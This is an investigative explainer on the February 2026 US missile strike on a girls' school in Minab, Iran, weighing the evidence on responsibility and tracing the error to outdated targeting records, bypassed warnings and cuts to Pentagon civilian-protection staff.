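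The two explanations are inconsistent. On 7 March Trump argued that Iran's weapons were too inaccurate to hit their targets, but a Tomahawk is a precision weapon. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) reports that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, asked the White House for evidence that Iran was responsible. A spokesperson referred it to Trump's own remarks about other countries having Tomahawks.

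On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible and traced the error to outdated data. Asked about the article, Trump said, "I don't know about that." On 13 March Hegseth announced a higher-level investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, according to Reuters (2026). The Washington Post called the announcement a tacit acknowledgement of responsibility.

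Trump later said that "mistakes are made" and that "nobody did that on purpose", which sounds like a description of an American error. In late June, however, he said that he had not read the Pentagon's report, that there had been "missiles flying all over the place", and that "I don't think it was us." These remarks appear in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

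Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was complex and that the school was "located on an active" IRGC cruise missile base. Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) calls this a lie. It was certainly misleading, because the school was no longer part of the compound. Amnesty did link the compound to an IRGC missile brigade, so Cooper may have been relying on a military record of that link, but no published evidence shows that cruise missiles were there. His answer also makes little sense if Iran hit the school, because what the IRGC kept next door matters mainly as a reason for the US to attack.

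CENTCOM never backed Trump's claim. Its spokesperson told The Intercept that it "would be inappropriate to comment" during an investigation, and CENTCOM sent the same sentence to PolitiFact and other outlets. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Refuses to Endorse Trump Claim That Iran Bombed Girls’ School* (2026) therefore reads too much into the comment when it suggests that it was aimed at the president. CENTCOM's response to a second strike is a better indication of its position. About two hours after the attack on Minab, a missile killed 21 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, also in southern Iran. Reason reports that CENTCOM blamed an Iranian cruise missile, even though video and physical evidence pointed to a new US Army weapon. CENTCOM was therefore willing to blame Iran publicly, but did not do so over Minab.

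Like the Trump administration, the Obama administration changed its account after a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. It first described the damage as a side effect of nearby fighting, then said that Afghan forces had asked for the strike, and only later admitted that US forces had targeted the hospital by mistake.

### The rumours of an Iranian misfire

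The claim that Iran hit its own school was circulating online a week before Trump made it. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), published on 2 March, describes how it spread. Iranian monarchist accounts said that a rocket launched by the IRGC from the neighbouring base had failed and hit the school. Some Israeli pages spread a version involving a failed attempt to intercept an incoming missile.

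The main evidence was a photograph that supposedly showed the launch. Ali Noorani, an X user, established that it came from Zanjan, a north-western city about 800 miles (1,300 kilometres) from Minab. The photograph shows snow-capped mountains, and none are visible from Minab.

On 1 March similar accounts claimed that the IRGC had confessed, and shared a screenshot that they said came from official Iranian channels. The journalist Jasper Nathaniel traced it to a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Iran has never accepted responsibility, and its officials have blamed the US and Israel from the start.

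Other false claims cast doubt on whether the attack had happened. Some users said the footage of the ruined school was old and came from Pakistan. AI chatbots wrongly identified a photograph of graves being dug in Minab as showing a different disaster, until fact-checkers confirmed it was authentic. According to Democracy Now!, Trump also suggested that images of the bombed school could be "AI". The AI-generated pictures in early Iranian reports must have added to these doubts.

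The photograph that people offered as evidence of a stray Iranian missile in Minab is from Zanjan, so it does not support the claim. An Iranian missile could still have gone astray in Minab, and the physical evidence is a better test of that.

### Where US and Israeli forces were striking

The US and Israel had divided their targets in Iran by region. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 4 March that the first American strikes had concentrated on the south, while Israel had "predominantly" attacked air defences in the north. Minab is in the far south. The Canadian broadcaster CBC noted that the US had also attacked the naval base at Bandar Abbas, to the west, and facilities at Konarak, 400 kilometres to the south-east.

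A US military map had two target symbols near Minab but did not name the city, according to a Washington Post analysis reported in The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026). A PBS NewsHour segment carried by WHYY also noted a mark at Minab on the map.

Israel's statements fit this division. Lieutenant Colonel Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, said on 4 March that Israel did not know who was responsible and was not aware of any Israeli operation in the area. This denial would be weak evidence alone, because Israel was one of the two attacking countries, but it agrees with what the United States had said about the campaign.

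The map makes it very likely that US forces attacked something in Minab, but it does not show which buildings they hit. The word "predominantly" also allows for some Israeli strikes in the south, and knowing where the attackers were operating does not rule out an Iranian accident there.

### What the satellite images show

Satellite images are the best evidence against a misfire. A failed rocket comes down in one place or scatters pieces over a wide area. Human Rights Watch counted at least eight impact sites in the compound and the school. The New York Times found that precision strikes had hit at least six IRGC buildings as well as the school, and had completely destroyed four of them. The Washington Post counted damage at 11 or more sites across the area. The totals differ because analysts define separate impacts differently and cover areas of different sizes, but even the lowest total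 is far too high for one stray missile.

The strikes were also accurate. NPR consulted Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who study war damage from satellite data at Oregon State University. They estimated the centre of each explosion and described the results as "pretty clean", meaning that the blasts were centred on buildings, not scattered between them. CBC concluded that this was a precision attack and thought that either a weapon had failed or US intelligence had made a serious mistake about the school. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, reported on 5 March that several missiles had hit the area.

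Human Rights Watch (2026) found small, round holes in the roofs of damaged buildings, which indicate that weapons went through the roofs before exploding inside. From this and other damage, it concluded that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons, and that the damage did not come from weapons whose guidance or engines had failed.

A former Pentagon specialist in civilian harm told The Intercept that the holes suggested a nearly vertical descent, and took this as a sign of a longer-range weapon. That inference is less secure, because many types of missile and bomb can dive steeply onto a target. The specialist also said that the attack came an hour before any reported Iranian retaliation. If that figure was based on early estimates of the strike time, the later correction to about 11:22 reduces the gap to less than half an hour.

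Satellite images cannot show whose weapons made the holes. Israel, like the United States, has accurate guided missiles and bombs, and the former official said both countries routinely use the weapons involved. Investigators needed to see a missile or part of one to tell which country's weapons they were.

### The missile in the video

On 8 March, Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, released a seven-second video. It shows a missile hitting a building in the compound while smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. Bellingcat identified the missile as a US Tomahawk the same day in *Video Shows US Tomahawk Missile Strike Next to Girls' School in Iran*. Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher and former US Army bomb-disposal technician, said it was the first footage to show that the US had struck the area.

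Bellingcat located the video by matching its trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables to satellite images. It used shadows to check the time of day and found no signs of editing or AI generation. AP located the video separately, and its reporter Frankel mentions a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles among the features that matched.

The identification of the missile rests mainly on its shape. A Tomahawk is about six metres long and has straight wings with a span of about 2.6 metres. The Washington Post (2026) showed the video to eight munitions experts, who said the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in missiles and satellite imagery, was more cautious, calling it "consistent with" a Tomahawk in OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), a republished NPR report. The report noted that the video's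 poor quality made precise identification difficult. Iran has cruise missiles that use similar technology, but Lewis said they look different, and N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, ruled out Iran's Soumar missile.

The Mehr video does not show what hit the school. The missile lands on another building, which NPR thought was probably the clinic. This seemed a minor gap in March, when Carlos Gonzales, Bellingcat's head of research, said the school had probably been struck in the same attack. It became more important after Bellingcat used two further videos, released by Iran's foreign ministry, to distinguish the morning wave from the later one. One shows missiles hitting the area around the school. The other shows Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings in the compound, apparently in the later wave. If NPR was right about the clinic, the Mehr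 video probably also shows the later wave, filmed when the school was already in ruins.

The footage therefore proves that US missiles hit the compound on 28 February, but it may not show the weapons that fell in the morning. Iranian authorities and news agencies also chose which videos to release, and independent journalists could not collect their own. That could have affected what the outside world saw of the attack, but it would not explain why an American missile appears in the footage.

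### Does Iran have Tomahawks?

There is no evidence that Iran has Tomahawk missiles. *Fact-checking Trump's claim that Iran has Tomahawk missiles* (Jacobson, 2026), a PolitiFact article that PBS republished, rated the claim false. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told PolitiFact that the only countries using Tomahawks besides the United States were the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands. None of these four was fighting Iran, and Israel is not among them. The US approved sales to Japan only in 2023 and to the Netherlands in 2025.

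Tomahawks are not generic, though Trump was right that the US sells them abroad. Raytheon, an American company, makes them for the US military, and the US government decides which allies may buy them. CNN fact-checker Dale found no sign that Iran had ever had any (*Trump’s latest false, unproven, and contradictory claims about the Iran war*).

PolitiFact also pointed to a video, released by CENTCOM itself, that shows Navy ships launching several Tomahawks on 28 February. The video does not show where the missiles landed, but it confirms that the US was using Tomahawks against Iran on the day of the strike.

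Trump's theory requires Iran to have secretly acquired a closely controlled American missile and fired it at its own territory while the United States was attacking with the same type of missile. Neither he nor the White House has offered evidence for any part of this.

### The missile fragments

Iran's state broadcaster released photographs of missile fragments on display near the ruined school. The New York Times found a US defence department code on the fragments. One part was an antenna for the satellite link that lets a Tomahawk exchange data with its operators in flight. The antenna carried the name of Ball Aerospace & Technologies, a Colorado company that now belongs to the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems.

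Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, also used the markings to connect the debris to an order that the US Naval Air Systems Command placed with Raytheon on 24 September 2014. The order was for 231 Tomahawk Block IV missiles and cost $251,133,201, or about $1.1 million per missile. The contract identifies the batch but not the individual missile, the ship that fired it or the place where it landed.

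Outsiders have to rely on Iran's word for where the fragments were found. No independent investigator watched anyone recover them, and Iran could have collected them from another part of the compound or from any other site where a Tomahawk had landed. Photographs are only partial evidence of responsibility, and Jenzen-Jones said in early March that experts would have to examine remnants of the missile to establish it more definitively. The head of the judiciary in Hormozgan said on 1 March that officials had seized the remains of the bombs and sent them for analysis, so Iran may still have everything an outside laboratory would need.

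It is much less likely that Iran forged the parts. Iran would have had to make convincing American components and mark them correctly within about ten days, during a war, when real Tomahawk debris was probably lying nearby.

### Could one Iranian missile have hit the school during the US attack?

The most plausible version of Trump's claim would be that the US attacked the compound and a stray Iranian weapon, perhaps an air-defence missile, hit the school at the same time. Neither the Mehr video nor the fragments can rule this out, because the video shows a different building and nobody outside Iran can confirm where the fragments came from.

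The sequence of explosions makes it very unlikely that a stray weapon hit the school. The explosion at the school was the fourth in a series only seconds apart. A stray weapon would have had to hit the one building with its own wall and gates in the middle of that series, as accurately as the guided missiles around it. It would also have needed a warhead large enough to bring down more than half of a two-storey building, whereas air-defence missiles mostly carry warheads that scatter fragments to damage aircraft.

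Evidence from inside the US government further weakens the theory that a stray missile hit the school. People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list, so an attack on it was part of the American plan. In September the UN fact-finding mission also attributed the strike to the US.

### What officials knew, and when

Bloomberg News, citing officials involved in the inquiry, reported on 18 September that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. Iran's state-run Press TV repeated the finding the next day in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which adds no independent confirmation.

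They could have known so quickly by comparing the school's location with the military's record of where it aimed each Tomahawk. Volunteers found the location from public videos and satellite images within the first two days, and the US military has far better sources.

An official who spoke to the Associated Press in the summer described a slower process. The official said that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, and knew when the news came out that it had carried out strikes nearby, but needed time to verify Iran's claim that a school had been hit. These accounts are compatible if some staff quickly understood that a US missile had hit the building, while the military as a whole took longer to confirm that it was a school. Alternatively, Bloomberg's sources, speaking more than six months later, may have remembered an early suspicion as knowledge.

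A source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened and that the cause was "obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The military's view first became public on 5 March, when Reuters reported, citing two unnamed US officials, that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. Officials told AP, CBS News and The Wall Street Journal the same. Reuters's sources did not rule out new evidence that would clear the US, a qualification FactCheck.org repeated. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, responded that the investigation had reached no conclusions and that it was "irresponsible and false" to say otherwise. She was right that there was no final conclusion, but she did not mention what investigators already thought.

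Trump blamed Iran two days after that report. By 11 March the officials' language had become firmer. The New York Times said the preliminary inquiry had "determined" that the US was responsible. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites two sources who confirmed that US forces had hit the school by accident. Officials who had seen the findings told The New York Times they were uneasy because the president had said something different.

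### What had Trump been told?

This is still unclear. Reason says that the CIA originally told Trump an Iranian missile had hit the school and that he repeated this publicly. If so, his statement on 7 March came from bad intelligence. Reason still calls the claim a lie, but it would be one only if he no longer believed what the CIA had told him. Reason does not say when the briefing took place or what the CIA based it on. The agency might have made its own mistake or passed on an early report that drew on the same rumours as the social media posts.

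The Intercept links Trump's claim directly to those posts, but the resemblance does not prove that he had seen them. Trump said only that he was going by "what I've seen".

It is also unknown whether anyone had told Trump about the investigators' view before 7 March. News organisations had published it two days earlier, but staff do not necessarily show a president every such report, and Hegseth, who was in a position to know more, did not correct Trump in front of the reporters. A record of Trump's briefings between 28 February and 7 March would settle the question, but none has become public.

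Trump's later statements are harder to excuse as ignorance. On 11 March a reporter asked him about the US military inquiry's reported preliminary finding that the US was responsible. In late June he said he had seen nothing to suggest a US strike, though he had heard of this finding more than three months earlier. He may have chosen not to read the report or not to believe the coverage.

### Has the US government accepted responsibility?

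The United States had not formally accepted responsibility for the strike by 9 November 2026, the latest date for which there is a clear account of its position. That day, Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cited the strike, and the Pentagon still said its investigation was continuing. As of early December, no formal acceptance since then is known.

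Some headlines suggested that the US government had accepted responsibility. One, republished on Newswav in March, said the Pentagon had admitted that a US missile struck the school. This was based on anonymous officials describing preliminary findings, who were speaking without permission and could not accept responsibility on the government's behalf.

In the closest thing to an official acknowledgement, quoted by Airwars, the US had said by June that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base, but had not officially admitted harming civilians. The US thereby conceded that its forces were striking in the same place at the same time, but not that one of their missiles hit the school.

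Members of Congress had asked Cooper for a plainer answer in May. He said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked whether he could already acknowledge that the US had made a mistake and was responsible, even if the military needed more time to work out how to prevent another. Cooper did not acknowledge either point.

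## How did a school come to be on the US target list?

The most likely explanation is that US intelligence records still listed the school building as part of the IRGC base, and nobody corrected them before CENTCOM used them to set coordinates. Officials described this error to five news organisations in March 2026. Later reports said that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and that commanders went ahead despite warnings that their data was old. Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and no outsider has published the records.

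### How the US prepares a fixed target

The compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff choose and study in advance, unlike a vehicle or launcher that forces find during the fighting. It had probably been on a list that the US has compiled over decades, according to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pentagon's targeting manual, Joint Publication 3-60, and related instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the steps from an intelligence file to a strike. In practice the steps overlap, and staff repeat some of them.

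| Step | What staff do | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Record the site's location and function, and keep both current | A military building that has become a school |
| Target development | Study the site, explain why it matters to the enemy and choose aim points | Buildings that no longer belong to the site |
| Vetting | Ask intelligence agencies whether the supporting intelligence is accurate | Old or mistaken identifications |
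| Validation | Check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement | Places of no military use, or that the law protects |
| No-strike check | Compare the target with the register of protected places | Schools and hospitals already on the register |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Work out who and what is within reach of the blast | Civilians and protected buildings near the aim point |
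| Approval | Present the target to a commander, who decides | Doubts that earlier checks left open |

The DIA maintains the main database. Each place in it has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Responsibility for the Minab entry probably lay with either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. The New York Times reports that officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images.

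Vetting checks whether the intelligence about a target is right, while validation checks whether attacking the target would be useful and lawful if that intelligence is right. A school that the database lists as a naval building could therefore pass validation without anyone making a new mistake. Yet vetting is optional under current doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting.

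The no-strike list protects a place only if someone has listed it correctly. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that might have stopped the strike did not have the embassy's correct location, and military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work that had "suffered in recent years".

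Staff estimate civilian harm for each aim point, which should have given them a separate chance to find the school. By Amnesty's measurement, the nearest other building under attack was about 74 metres from the school. A Tomahawk's warhead weighs roughly 450 kilograms, so a careful estimate for that building would have had to consider what stood around it, and a recent image would have shown the school's yards and gates. Staff should have found the clinic, which opened in 2025 and was also hit, in the same way. None of the reports explains how staff made these estimates, or whether they made them.

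Albergotti's sources also said that people check each target a final time 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. They would have had little reason to ask without a newer image beside the old one. Legal advisers also review targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them. The officer who approved this target has not been publicly named.

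### The outdated record

The New York Times gave the first account of the error on 11 March. It reported that CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, and that the DIA's "target coding", probably the code that records what a place is used for, marked the school building as military. On this account, the failure began with the database entry, and whoever should have verified the entry at CENTCOM missed the error. The newspaper cited US officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings but did not say how many. Investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had newer data.

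Other outlets quickly reported much the same. Reuters (2026) cited two sources for the use of old intelligence, as did Cohen and colleagues at CNN. An AP story, published by KTNV as *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, cited one person familiar with the preliminary finding for the DIA's role. The agreement among these outlets is weaker evidence than it may appear, because all of them were describing the same preliminary findings and the same few officials may have spoken to several reporters.

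The Washington Post's article of the same day is harder to reconcile with other accounts. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen people in the US and Israel, but only three of them described how the building appeared in the targeting records or plans. One said officials had identified it as a factory and approved it for attack. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the US had hit the school by accident or mistaken it for the depot. The third said only that there had been "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the list. A US official separately told the Post that an intelligence error was probably to blame.

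The descriptions "naval base", "factory" and "arms depot" may all come from the same set of records, since a target database can have one entry for a base and others for buildings inside it, each with its own description. But the school building had reportedly once been the compound's command headquarters, so if the US record called it a factory, the entry may have been wrong even before the school opened.

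The New York Times later reported that targeting staff had used images that had not been updated for seven years, according to InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Bloomberg article. By 2019, seven years before the strike, the building already looked like a school from above. If staff did use those images, their age alone cannot explain the mistake. Someone must have looked at them without recognising a school, or trusted the label and not looked closely.

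Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria was 10 to 20 years old. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

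In March, The Washington Post could not rule out that Israel had supplied bad data, but the later reports all trace the error to American records, which makes this unlikely. Two people familiar with the planning told the Post that many locations on the two countries' target lists came from Israeli intelligence. Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked or discussed this target with their military, and a military spokesman said repeated checks had found no connection.

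### The analyst's note

On 26 June Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that a US intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran had noticed years earlier that a site on file as an IRGC naval facility had become a school. According to one of Manson's sources, the analyst recorded this in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The information never reached commanders. At least two databases that analysts use to comment on images have never been connected to the target database.

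The Decoder credits the same findings to the Los Angeles Times, but the two outlets' articles are almost certainly one piece of reporting, because the details match and the DIA's reply in the story was to Bloomberg. Manson cited people familiar with the matter without saying how many. The New York Times had previously reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Both accounts could be true of the same analyst. In July, according to The New Arab, a CNN source also said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings never reached the database. That supports Manson's account, unless the source was one of hers or was repeating her article.

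The reports do not say whether the analyst could have changed the database entry, or how to send a correction to someone who could. On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth to describe the formal procedures for raising a concern about a target and for reviewing it afterwards. Kaine also asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after US intelligence "warned that it should be removed". That claim goes further than the published reports, in which the analyst recorded a change of use but did not ask anyone to remove the target.

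According to Manson's sources, staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the database. This is a more serious failure than the lost note, because one analyst's comment can easily disappear in a large bureaucracy, but each review was another chance to notice a school that anyone could see from above. The reviewers may have checked the entry only against the database itself. Kaine wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. If "revalidated" is the right word, it would help explain the failure, because validation takes the underlying intelligence as given.

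The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, after the strike. The unpublished document, which Manson saw, calls for everyone involved in targeting to share standardised intelligence and not depend on local databases. It also acknowledges that targeting happens in many places at once and that no single system yet connects them. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on later Bloomberg reporting, says that Maven, the software staff used to assemble strikes, cannot correct the authoritative database.

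### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN, citing three sources, reported on 7 July that senior commanders had received warnings about old intelligence before the war and gone ahead anyway. According to Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, the sources said that commanders received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab describes the warnings as repeated alerts built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of the three sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen repeated these findings on 16 July in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and added that the sources said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

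If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that some of the data was badly out of date and approved the strikes without having it checked. That would shift part of the blame from the people who kept the records to the people who used them. In March it was still possible to think that CENTCOM had trusted data it had no reason to doubt.

But the warnings seem to have been general. CNN's sources said that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was old, not that a particular building in Minab was a school. If the alerts were automatic and appeared on hundreds of entries, a commander might have treated them as routine. The alerts would still have been a reason to order checks, but ignoring them is different from ignoring a specific warning about children.

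CNN's account is also hard to reconcile with Manson's. If staff had reviewed the site several times since 2019, its entry should not have looked so out of date. Perhaps they did the reviews in tools that, like the analyst's note, did not update the date in the main database. Or the alerts may have been about other targets, and CNN's sources may have assumed that Minab was among them. The dates in the entry's edit history would show which explanation is right.

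Twenty-five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described both the lost note and the ignored warnings in a letter to Hegseth and Cooper on 13 July. They relied on press reports and were still asking for the investigation, so the letter does not corroborate either claim. They fairly objected to the excuse of haste on the grounds that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

### How much time was there to check?

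Bloomberg published its longest account, *Inside the U.S. 'Kill Chain' That Destroyed an Iranian School*, on 18 September. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, but the articles summarising it do not say how many. Press TV took the phrase "cascade of preventable failures" for its headline. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a longer summary in a newsletter, lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Its title is misleading, since AI is only one of the three causes and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any of them.

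The article's main addition to the history of the target is that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. An order for an extensive opening assault came in the last days of February, and US forces went on to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, work on target lists that once took hours took minutes.

This agrees with CNN's account that commanders were in a hurry. In March, three people familiar with US vetting likewise told The Washington Post that older targets might not have had updated vetting because of the speed and scale of the campaign. Another person told the Post that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but it is not clear whether the school was one of them. A former senior defence official would have been surprised if it was not already on a list, and Manson's account of repeated reviews also suggests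 that the school was an old target.

There was probably not enough time to fully update every target. Starting in 2017, US intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand old targets in North Korea with new satellite images and other intelligence. If "several thousand" means 3,000, a thousand targets would have taken about four months at that rate. The US build-up in the region began in January, less than two months before the war.

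A quick look at each target would have taken much less work. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. The New York Times reported that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with US commands. Those analysts had other work, and some targets would have needed much longer than ten minutes. But a short comparison of two images can reveal features like the walls, gates and playing field in Minab. Commanders could also have left out targets with old intelligence until someone had checked them.

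Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian protection, lists the questions that someone should have asked about the site, including whether it was still military and whether civilians were there, and says that "none of that happened". Neither man took part in planning the strike.

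The rush explains why checks in February may have been poor, but not why the entry was still wrong after several years of peace.

### Did the US mean to hit another building?

The US may have made a simple aiming error, entering coordinates that fell on the school when it meant to destroy another building, such as the arms depot that one of The Washington Post's sources mentioned. That source did not know whether this had happened. The afternoon wave slightly supports this explanation, because planners who had missed a building in the morning would want to attack again, but they could also have planned two waves from the start.

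The other evidence suggests that the building was misidentified, rather than that its coordinates were wrong. People familiar with the strike told the Post that the school building was on the target list, and sources told The New York Times that the DIA's code marked it as military. The other blasts were also centred on buildings, so there is no sign that the whole set of coordinates had shifted.

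An official's explanation for the long investigation also fits the outdated record better than a wrong digit in a coordinate. The official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CENTCOM's later changes to its procedures would also do little to prevent a typing error. According to The Yeshiva World, the command strengthened the review and refreshing of planned targets and gave analysts more public information about civilian activity nearby.

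The depot story amounts to the same thing as the outdated record if officials believed that the school building itself was the depot. In that case, the missiles hit their intended target, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

### Could a US missile have malfunctioned?

A Tomahawk navigates using satellite signals, motion sensors and stored maps that it compares with the ground below. When one of these fails, the missile can land far from its target, and there is no reason it would hit a neighbouring building in particular. Later findings indicated that two missiles hit the school. For a malfunction to explain this, both would have had to fail and hit the same place in an otherwise accurate salvo. Human Rights Watch's analysis of the damage also suggested that a malfunction was unlikely.

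In early March, before officials had described the target data, CBC still considered a weapon failure possible. No published account of the inquiry has mentioned a weapon failure since. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which check whether a strike hit its intended target. Cohen's sources, who blamed outdated intelligence, said these stages indicated that the US was responsible. Trump told Fox News in July that it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the incident.

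### Did the US knowingly attack a school?

Iran says the US attacked the school deliberately. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a UN debate in late March that the school had suffered a "calculated, phased assault". The quotation comes from an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which a forum user, E. Pluribus Unum (2026), reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. The accuracy of the missiles, the fact that pupils were visible in satellite images and the later wave of strikes can all seem to support Araghchi's claim.

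The strike's accuracy shows only that the US hit the building it had chosen, not what the people who chose it thought it was. The images don't show this either, because only someone who looked at them could have seen the school. The afternoon strikes are not known to have hit the school again.

The 2019 note is better evidence for the charge that the attack was deliberate, because it means at least one person in US intelligence knew about the school. But for the charge to be true, someone who chose or approved the target in 2026 must also have known. According to the reports, the note stayed in a separate system, and the entry used for targeting still described a military site. Officials had an interest in calling the attack an accident, though they also gave reporters details that embarrassed their own commanders, such as the bypassed warnings.

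Hegseth came closest to giving a reason for deliberately attacking a school. On 10 March he said that Iran was firing missiles "from schools and hospitals". When The Washington Post asked his office to elaborate, it pointed to the same remarks. He did not say that this school had been a launch site, and neither Human Rights Watch nor Forensic Architecture found evidence of military use there. Officials who believed the school was a launch site would also have had no need to attribute the strike to old data.

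The reviews between 2019 and 2026 are the least understood part of the explanation that the strike was an accident. If a reviewer recognised the school and still left the building on the list, the strike would look much less like an accident. No report describes a reviewer doing this, but the reviewers' names, notes and source images are still secret.

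## Would the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff have caught the error?

The staff might have caught the error. Looking for schools near planned targets was part of their job, and a short check would have found this one. By February 2026 the Pentagon had lost nearly 90% of these staff, and CENTCOM reportedly had one left. But the outdated record had gone uncorrected even in the years when the programme was at its largest. Nobody has shown that a full team would have reviewed this target, or that commanders would have listened if it had.

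### What the programme did

The programme is called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that strike and a New York Times series on deaths from US air strikes pushed Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, to act. In August 2022 the Pentagon released an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025.

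Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 to provide research, training and advice. Other staff worked inside the regional commands, and CENTCOM was one of the first to get a team. At its peak the programme had just under 200 people and cost around $80 million a year, including $7 million for the Center.

Before a strike, staff mapped the "civilian environment", meaning the infrastructure that ordinary people depend on and how they move around. They also checked and updated the no-strike list. Ryan explains in *Pete Hegseth's Hostility to Battlefield Restraint*, an article for The Atlantic, that some staff at CENTCOM and elsewhere had the job of steering planners away from schools and suggesting alternatives to targets that put many civilians at risk. Others acted as a "red team", a group that challenges the assumptions behind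 a plan. In the action plan, red teams are a protection against mistaken identification, which seems to have happened in Minab.

Former staff told ProPublica that for Iran this work would have started months before the war, when the order came to plan a campaign. The system was meant to work that way, but it lost most of its staff before anyone could test it in a campaign of this size.

### How many posts the Pentagon cut

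ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which draws on internal memos, reports that Hegseth gave the military's top commanders three options for the programme in early 2025: cut 65% of the staff, keep one small office in Washington, or abolish it. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options. CENTCOM's leaders pressed to keep all 16 of their staff and said they needed at least nine. Only the Army's civilian leadership wanted to end the programme, calling it redundant.

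The cuts went ahead without a formal announcement. In March 2025 an Army official told The Washington Post (2025) that nobody had been fired, but acknowledged that the administration had made eliminating the Center a priority. That May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. Congress has not done so, and a much smaller Center remains open.

| | Before the cuts | After | Reduction |
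|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About 24, some part-time | About 88% |
| The Center | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| CENTCOM, higher starting figure | 16 | 1 | 94% |
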